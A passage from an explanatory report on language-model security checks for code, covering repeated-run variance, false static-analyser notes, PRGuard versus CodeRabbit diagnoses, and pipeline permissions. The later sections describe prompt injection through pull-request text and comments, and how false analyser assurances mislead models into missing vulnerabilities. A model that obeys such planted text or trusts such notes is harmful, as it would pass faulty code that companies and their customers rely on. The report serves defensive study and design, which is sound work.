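Better reports create more work for the people who repair the code. Aas expects that some projects will "drown under the volume" and that many lack the money, staff or will to examine their code with language models. Some can repair a fault but cannot quickly get the new version to their users. Attackers can use the same models to look for the faults that remain.

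A company can end up with the same problem on a smaller scale. If the insurer's scans of its existing code find 15 real faults a week and its developers can repair 10, it will have a backlog of 260 known faults after a year. A more accurate model would not shorten this backlog and might well lengthen it. Checks on pull requests need not add to it, because a blocking check can hold a change until the fault is fixed. For the older code, the company has to decide which faults to repair first. It needs severity ratings to do this, and Aas says the models still often get them wrong.

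## Experiments on when and why the checks fail

Records from daily use seldom show why a check failed, because the code, the model and the staff all change at the same time. In an experiment, researchers can change one condition at a time and see whether the verdict changes. The simplest experiment is to repeat the check with all conditions the same.

### The same check, run again

Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026), in *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, had five configurations of Anthropic's Claude models scan ten small JavaScript projects, five times each with the same prompt. The researchers work for Snyk, which sells the fixed-rule scanner Snyk Code, and they used that scanner's findings as the answer key. All five scans turned up 134 of the 158 model findings that matched the key, but 22 of the 161 that did not. Another 80 of the findings outside the key appeared in one scan each. Snyk Code produced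 the same list every time.

Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection*, tested six models on four WordPress plugins, each with one known vulnerability. They paired each plugin with five prompts, which gave 20 tasks per model, and ran each task three times. Gemini 3.1 Pro got the same result all three times in 95% of its tasks, GPT-5.4 in 85%, Claude Opus 4.6 and MiniMax M2.5 in 75%, and two Qwen models in 50%. Gemini's consistency was so high partly because it kept missing the same vulnerabilities.

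The list of findings can also change considerably between runs even when the rate of agreement is high. In *The History Is the Detector* (2026), GPT-5 mini judged 8,115 places in the code of Pillow, a Python library for handling images, ten times. About 93% of the places got the same verdict every time. But each run reported between 125 and 147 faults, and of the 243 different faults reported across the ten runs, only 56 appeared in all ten. Nearly all the places were easy to pass as sound, so they raised the agreement rate without appearing on any run's list of faults. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) found similar variation among confirmed vulnerabilities. A single run found between 68% and 91% of those that the same model found across two runs.

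Newer models also give inconsistent verdicts, at least on doubtful cases. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, asked six models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, whether short Python and Java programs met their written requirements. In November 2026, 3,341 of the requests happened to go out twice, and the verdict changed in 88 cases (2.6%). But a second review reversed 28 (17%) of 167 rejections of programs labelled correct. The tests covered general correctness on small functions, which give a model little to read.

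Results can vary more for pull requests. In *From Verdict to Diagnosis*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran their system, PRGuard, twice on 44 pull requests with known vulnerabilities. The decision whether to block changed between the two runs for 8 pull requests with GPT-5.5 and 11 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Companies can reduce the randomness by setting the model's "temperature" to zero, so that it always picks the most likely next word. This doesn't guarantee identical answers, and *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) attributes the remaining variation mainly to rounding. Computers round the results of long calculations, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and graphics processors don't always use the same order. If two words are almost equally likely, this small difference can change which one the model picks, which can then change the rest of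 the answer.

### Blocks that disappear and records that cannot be repeated

Suppose a check catches a particular faulty change 80% of the time, and the change can go through as soon as one run passes it. The chance that three runs all catch it is 0.8³, or 51%, so the fault has a 49% chance of getting through within three attempts. This can happen even if the developer isn't trying to cheat, because every new commit may start another run. Repeated runs also make false blocks more likely. If each run wrongly blocks a sound change 5% of the time, a developer who pushes ten commits has a 40% chance of at least one false block.

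A company can avoid some of this by keeping a block in place until someone changes the relevant code or a named person lifts the block. This rule is sensible, but none of these experiments tested it.

Because verdicts vary between runs, an auditor has to rely on the original log rather than a new run. *Demystifying AI Exploits* (Czarniak, 2026), guidance from Google's security consultancy Mandiant, recommends using one frozen version of a model in the pipeline so that the supplier cannot change it unnoticed. It also recommends keeping logs that nobody can alter. For a repair, these should record the model's version, the test results and who approved the merge. Freezing the version removes one cause of changing verdicts, but the repeated runs above differed even though the model's name stayed the same.

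### What a vote or a fixed rule can repair

Taking the majority verdict of several runs, as Du and colleagues did with Tencent's alarms, helps only with errors that vary between runs, and some errors occur in every run. In one of Snyk's test projects, a function whose name suggested a database query only printed the text it received. All 25 model runs reported a database attack there, although no database existed, so a vote would have confirmed the false alarm. In a test by Neef and colleagues, models missed a real vulnerability in all 90 attempts. The vulnerable plugin cleaned its input and then altered it in a way that undid the protection. According to the logs, models that had looked at the right lines stopped at the cleaning step.

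Voting usually did not help in Deshapriya and colleagues' tests of alarm sorting, and Farrag describes blocking checks based on repeated runs as untested. A security team could instead combine the findings from all runs. In the Pillow experiment, three runs together covered 76% of what all ten found, and five covered 86%. Combining findings could suit an advisory scan, but it also combines the false alarms. *The History Is the Detector* warns that more findings do not necessarily mean proportionally more real vulnerabilities.

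A fixed rule gives the same result on every run, so it also repeats its errors. In another of Snyk's test projects, all 25 model runs reported a database query built from unchecked input, but Snyk Code missed it every time. Tal and colleagues consider this a likely gap in their product. An engineer who learns of such a gap can write the missing rule once, whereas an error that appears in only some runs is harder to track down.

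The rule also needs stable input. Surikov (2026), in *Securing AI-Generated Code*, built a pipeline in which Claude models wrote and repaired code, and two fixed-rule scanners gave the final verdict of pass, partial or fail. Across ten runs of each task, an average of only 81% of runs ended in that task's most common verdict. The scanners' rules stayed the same, but the models wrote different code each time.

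### When the analyser is wrong

Hybrid checks give a model the output of a static analyser, which is sometimes false. In *Trusting the Tool* (October 2026), Liu and Gao tested whether models notice these errors. They used vulnerable and repaired versions of C and C++ functions from public projects. Their own analyser produced notes on each risky operation, such as reading an item from a list. Each note was either an assurance that a check protects the operation or an alarm that a check is missing.

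The researchers then changed only the notes. Some models got true notes about the lines that mattered. In other runs, the researchers gave the vulnerable version a false assurance, such as a claim that line 12 made sure a number was not negative, when the line only returned an error code. They gave the repaired version a false alarm, claiming that the check added by the repair was missing or did not work. A careful reader could disprove either kind of false note from the function itself. The study covered 916 pairs, 11 model configurations and 16,572 audits.

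In the main comparison, the model listed as deepseek-chat found 75% of the vulnerable functions with true notes and 64% with false assurances. In a replication with seven other models, false assurances lowered detection by 13 to 19 percentage points in four of them. False alarms never significantly lowered a model's accuracy. They raised deepseek-chat's accuracy on repaired functions from 67% to 79%, apparently because the model looked for the supposedly missing check and found it.

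The written answers fit this explanation. deepseek-chat disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. When the researchers asked it in a separate call to check each claim, it disproved 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. So it could usually recognise a false assurance when asked to check, but often didn't check during an ordinary audit. Kimi K2.6, by contrast, called most functions vulnerable, and neither kind of false note changed its answers much.

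The risk to a hybrid check therefore depends on what the analyser passes to the model. Suppose the insurance company's scanner reads an outdated plan and reports that a setting blocks all public access to the reports bucket. A model that receives this as a fact may not check the current setting. A false warning that the bucket is open would probably do less harm, since the model would look for the block and find it. This example extrapolates from Liu and Gao's experiments, which tested only single C and C++ functions with invented notes, not cloud configurations.

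A model that sorts alarms, as in the Tencent study, mainly handles the kind of claim it tends to check. It can also be too sceptical, as deepseek-chat was when it rejected 45% of the true warnings in the separate call. These rejections may be related to the real bugs that models dismiss when they sort alarms.

Liu and Gao tried eight ways of presenting the notes. Rewording assurances as claims to verify looked best at first. It raised accuracy from 64% to 82% when the assurances were false. On other functions, the gain was only about eight points and could have been due to chance. Removing all assurances did not help either, and it lowered recall by ten points when the notes were true.

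The best-supported remedy was a separate call that checks each note against the code and then shows the auditing model which notes the code contradicts. On 300 new pairs, it raised deepseek-chat's accuracy under false assurances from 54% to 66%, without lowering accuracy when the notes were true. For a second model, Qwen-Plus, the rise from 78% to 84% was not statistically significant. The remedy also doubles the number of calls. A company considering it should first test it on its own model, starting with the analyser's assurances.

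### Blocked for the wrong reason

A check can block a faulty change but report the wrong fault. Chen and colleagues describe a pull request for an automation platform that let users resume a saved run by sending its identifier. The code that looked up the run did not check which project it belonged to, so a user with the identifier could open another project's saved conversations. CodeRabbit, a widely used commercial review tool, blocked the change, but its comment was about how the user's browser displayed secrets.

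A developer who trusts that review will repair the display and submit the change again. This resolves the complaint but leaves the other projects' conversations exposed, and colleagues may look less closely because a security review has already led to a repair. A developer who sees that the complaint is mistaken may ask for an exception, which would remove a block that was correct, but for the wrong reason. The deceptive fixes that Alsaid and colleagues found show that even a correct diagnosis does not guarantee a good repair.

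Chen and colleagues measured this gap with 89 pull requests that had known vulnerabilities and 50 sound ones. For each faulty request, they wrote down beforehand which fault a review had to name and which facts in the code would prove it. They then scored separately whether the reviewer blocked the change, named the right fault, and cited the necessary evidence. Two language models proposed the scores for the diagnoses without being shown which system had written each review. Two people settled the disagreements and spot-checked the rest.

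The researchers compared CodeRabbit with PRGuard on 31 of the faulty requests, counting any critical or major security finding from CodeRabbit as a block. CodeRabbit blocked 24 changes but identified the right fault in only 16, so a third of its blocks were for the wrong reason. It identified none of the seven faults whose evidence lay in files that the change did not touch, compared with 16 of the other 24 faults. The insurance company's dashboard, whose fault shows only in a second file, would be a similar case.

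### How PRGuard reviews a change

PRGuard tries to narrow the gap by collecting evidence before it proposes a fault. Suppose a developer adds a page to the insurance company's dashboard that opens a quarterly report by its number, and forgets to check that the reader works in finance. An older page makes this check. PRGuard would review the change roughly like this:

1. An ordinary program collects code related to the change, such as the functions that call it and similar pages elsewhere.
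2. The model describes what the change does and marks anything it cannot tell as unknown. It doesn't propose a fault yet.
3. A search compares this description with a library of 21 known patterns of vulnerability and fetches more code that could settle the question, here the older page.
4. The model proposes a specific fault, that any reader can open any report by changing the number.
5. A separate model call tests each part of this claim against the code. It looks for proof that the reader controls the number, that no check stands in the way and that the company's other pages require one.
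6. A fixed rule sets the verdict. A confirmed fault blocks the change, and a partly supported one leads to a comment. The model then writes the review but cannot alter the verdict.

With DeepSeek V4 Pro, PRGuard blocked 22 of the 31 faulty changes and named the right fault in 22, six more than CodeRabbit. But a version of PRGuard using GPT-5.5 had originally discovered 12 of the 31 vulnerabilities, so the sample favours faults that PRGuard can diagnose. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias.

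| | CodeRabbit | PRGuard with DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| **19 faults from project histories** | | |
| Blocked | 14 | 12 |
| Right fault named | 12 | 12 |
| Blocked with the right fault and evidence | 12 | 9 |
| **12 faults that PRGuard had discovered** | | |
| Blocked | 10 | 10 |
| Right fault named | 4 | 10 |
| Blocked with the right fault and evidence | 4 | 10 |

PRGuard's entire lead comes from the 12 faults it had discovered. On the other 19, which came from project histories, the two systems identified the same number of faults, and CodeRabbit supported more of its blocks with the required evidence. A system can correctly block a fault for the wrong reason, as CodeRabbit did in six of its ten blocks on serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. How often this usually happens is much less certain, because only two of CodeRabbit's 14 blocks on the project-history faults were for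 the wrong reason.

The comparison of PRGuard with simpler versions of itself is more encouraging. When the models saw only the changed lines of those 19 requests, each cited the necessary evidence for six faults. With the full system, GPT-5.5 did so for 12 and DeepSeek for ten. The number of faults they named rose much less, from 13 to 14 for GPT-5.5 and from ten to 12 for DeepSeek. Chen and colleagues changed several parts of the system at once, so it is unclear which change helped.

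PRGuard can also make the opposite mistake of naming the right fault but letting the change through. On 63 faulty pull requests, a set that left out faults PRGuard had discovered itself, it named the right fault in 54 with GPT-5.5 but blocked only 43. A developer would still get a useful comment on some of the changes it let through. It also blocked five of the 50 sound changes. PRGuard's last step applies a fixed rule, but its verdicts still varied because the rule depends on the model's judgement of the evidence. In the 44 repeated reviews with GPT-5.5, the decision to block changed eight times, while whether it named the right fault changed twice.

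### Asking for an explanation and a repair

Farrag's results suggest that diagnosis is much easier when the model has all the evidence. Other language models judged that the explanation identified the planted fault in 99.5% of the reviews that correctly rejected a faulty program. The proposed repair passed the available tests in 93% of these reviews.

When Farrag asked only for a verdict, the models rejected 10.6% of the programs labelled correct. When the prompt also asked for an explanation and a repair, they rejected 16.0%. Some of these programs were in fact faulty, and with corrected labels the rates were 3.7% and 5.9%. The models caught about 99% of the faulty programs with either prompt. A pipeline that uses only the verdict would therefore get more false alarms from the longer prompt without any benefit, but a developer who has to make the repair might accept them to get the extra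 information. The developer would still need to test each proposed repair, because 17.5% of the repairs to programs labelled correct failed the tests or did not run.

Czarniak recommends requiring a reported fault to be proved with a small test that triggers it, and running the test again after the repair. For the dashboard page, the test would log in as a salesperson and request a report. If the salesperson still gets the report after the repair, the developer has fixed the wrong thing. Czarniak gives no results for this method but expects it to work best for faults with an obvious outcome, such as a crash. Tests of permissions are harder to interpret, because the code does not always show who is supposed to have access.

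### Text from outsiders

The errors described so far were accidental, but outsiders can also cause errors deliberately. A model in a pipeline reads text that outsiders can write, including descriptions of changes, code comments and documentation for outside components. In a prompt injection, the model treats such text as an instruction. This problem comes from how language models work, because they receive the company's instructions and the outsider's text in the same form. *GitInject*, a study from June 2026, found that every provider it tested was susceptible in some configuration.

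Telling the model to ignore such text is a weak defence. Liu and Gao cite Wu and Nita-Rotaru's experiment, in which separating unverifiable comments from the code protected models better than telling them to distrust the comments. Liu and Gao also cite Thornton's test on 100 samples, in which hostile comments had no significant effect on leading models. The danger seems to vary with the model and the set-up, so a company cannot assume that a result for one product holds for another.

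Because no filter is certain to catch everything, much of the defensive advice is about limiting what a misled model can do. PRGuard, for example, is read-only. It works on a sealed copy of the repository and does not run the code it reviews, and a pull request cannot make it fetch anything from the internet. Text in the change cannot add steps to the review, but it could still sway the model's judgement, and Chen and colleagues list prompt injection among the remaining risks. The design limits the harm to a wrong verdict, which is serious for a blocking check but much less so than a stolen password.

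### Permissions for a model that may be misled

Czarniak starts from the same assumption and advises companies to treat their own code as untrusted input. Before any text reaches the model, a fixed-rule program and a second, specialised model should remove sensitive data and block malicious instructions. The model's job should run in an isolated container with few rights on the host machine. Tests should use invented data instead of customer records.

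Models that propose repairs need some write access. Czarniak recommends giving each model its own machine identity, with a named person responsible for it, and a short-lived access token limited to the repository and branch under review. The model should only be able to open a pull request, and an engineer should review the repair before merging it. Meta's RADAR, by contrast, merges some AI-written changes without human review.

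The guidance does not itself call for read-only access, but a company can combine its advice with PRGuard's design and separate reading from acting. For the insurance company, the division might look like this:

| Step | Access it needs | Access to withhold |
|---|---|---|
| A model reads a change and judges it | A copy of the repository and a connection to the model's supplier | Cloud passwords, permission to write, the rest of the internet |
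| An ordinary program posts the verdict | Permission to comment on this pull request and set its check result | Permission to change code or merge |
| A model proposes a repair | A short-lived token for one branch | Permission to merge, other repositories |
| An engineer merges the change | Permission to merge | |

The program in the second row should accept only the fixed fields of the model's answer, such as the verdict and the line number. An outsider who misled the reading model could then cause a false comment or a wrong pass, but could not use the model to merge code or open the quarterly reports. The engineer's approval protects against a wrong pass only if the engineer reads the change as well as the model's summary.

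Czarniak also advises companies to treat third-party add-ons for the model as untrusted software, because an update can make a harmless add-on dangerous. Security staff should log what the model reads and does, watch for internal data leaving the company, and have people attack the system before it goes into use.

These controls are all recommended practice, but the guidance includes no experiment comparing pipelines with and without them, so it doesn't show how many attacks they would stop. A company can still test the permissions without predicting how a model will behave. An engineer can use the reading job's token to try to merge a change, write to another repository and open the reports bucket. All three attempts should fail, and the pipeline can repeat them automatically whenever somebody changes its settings.
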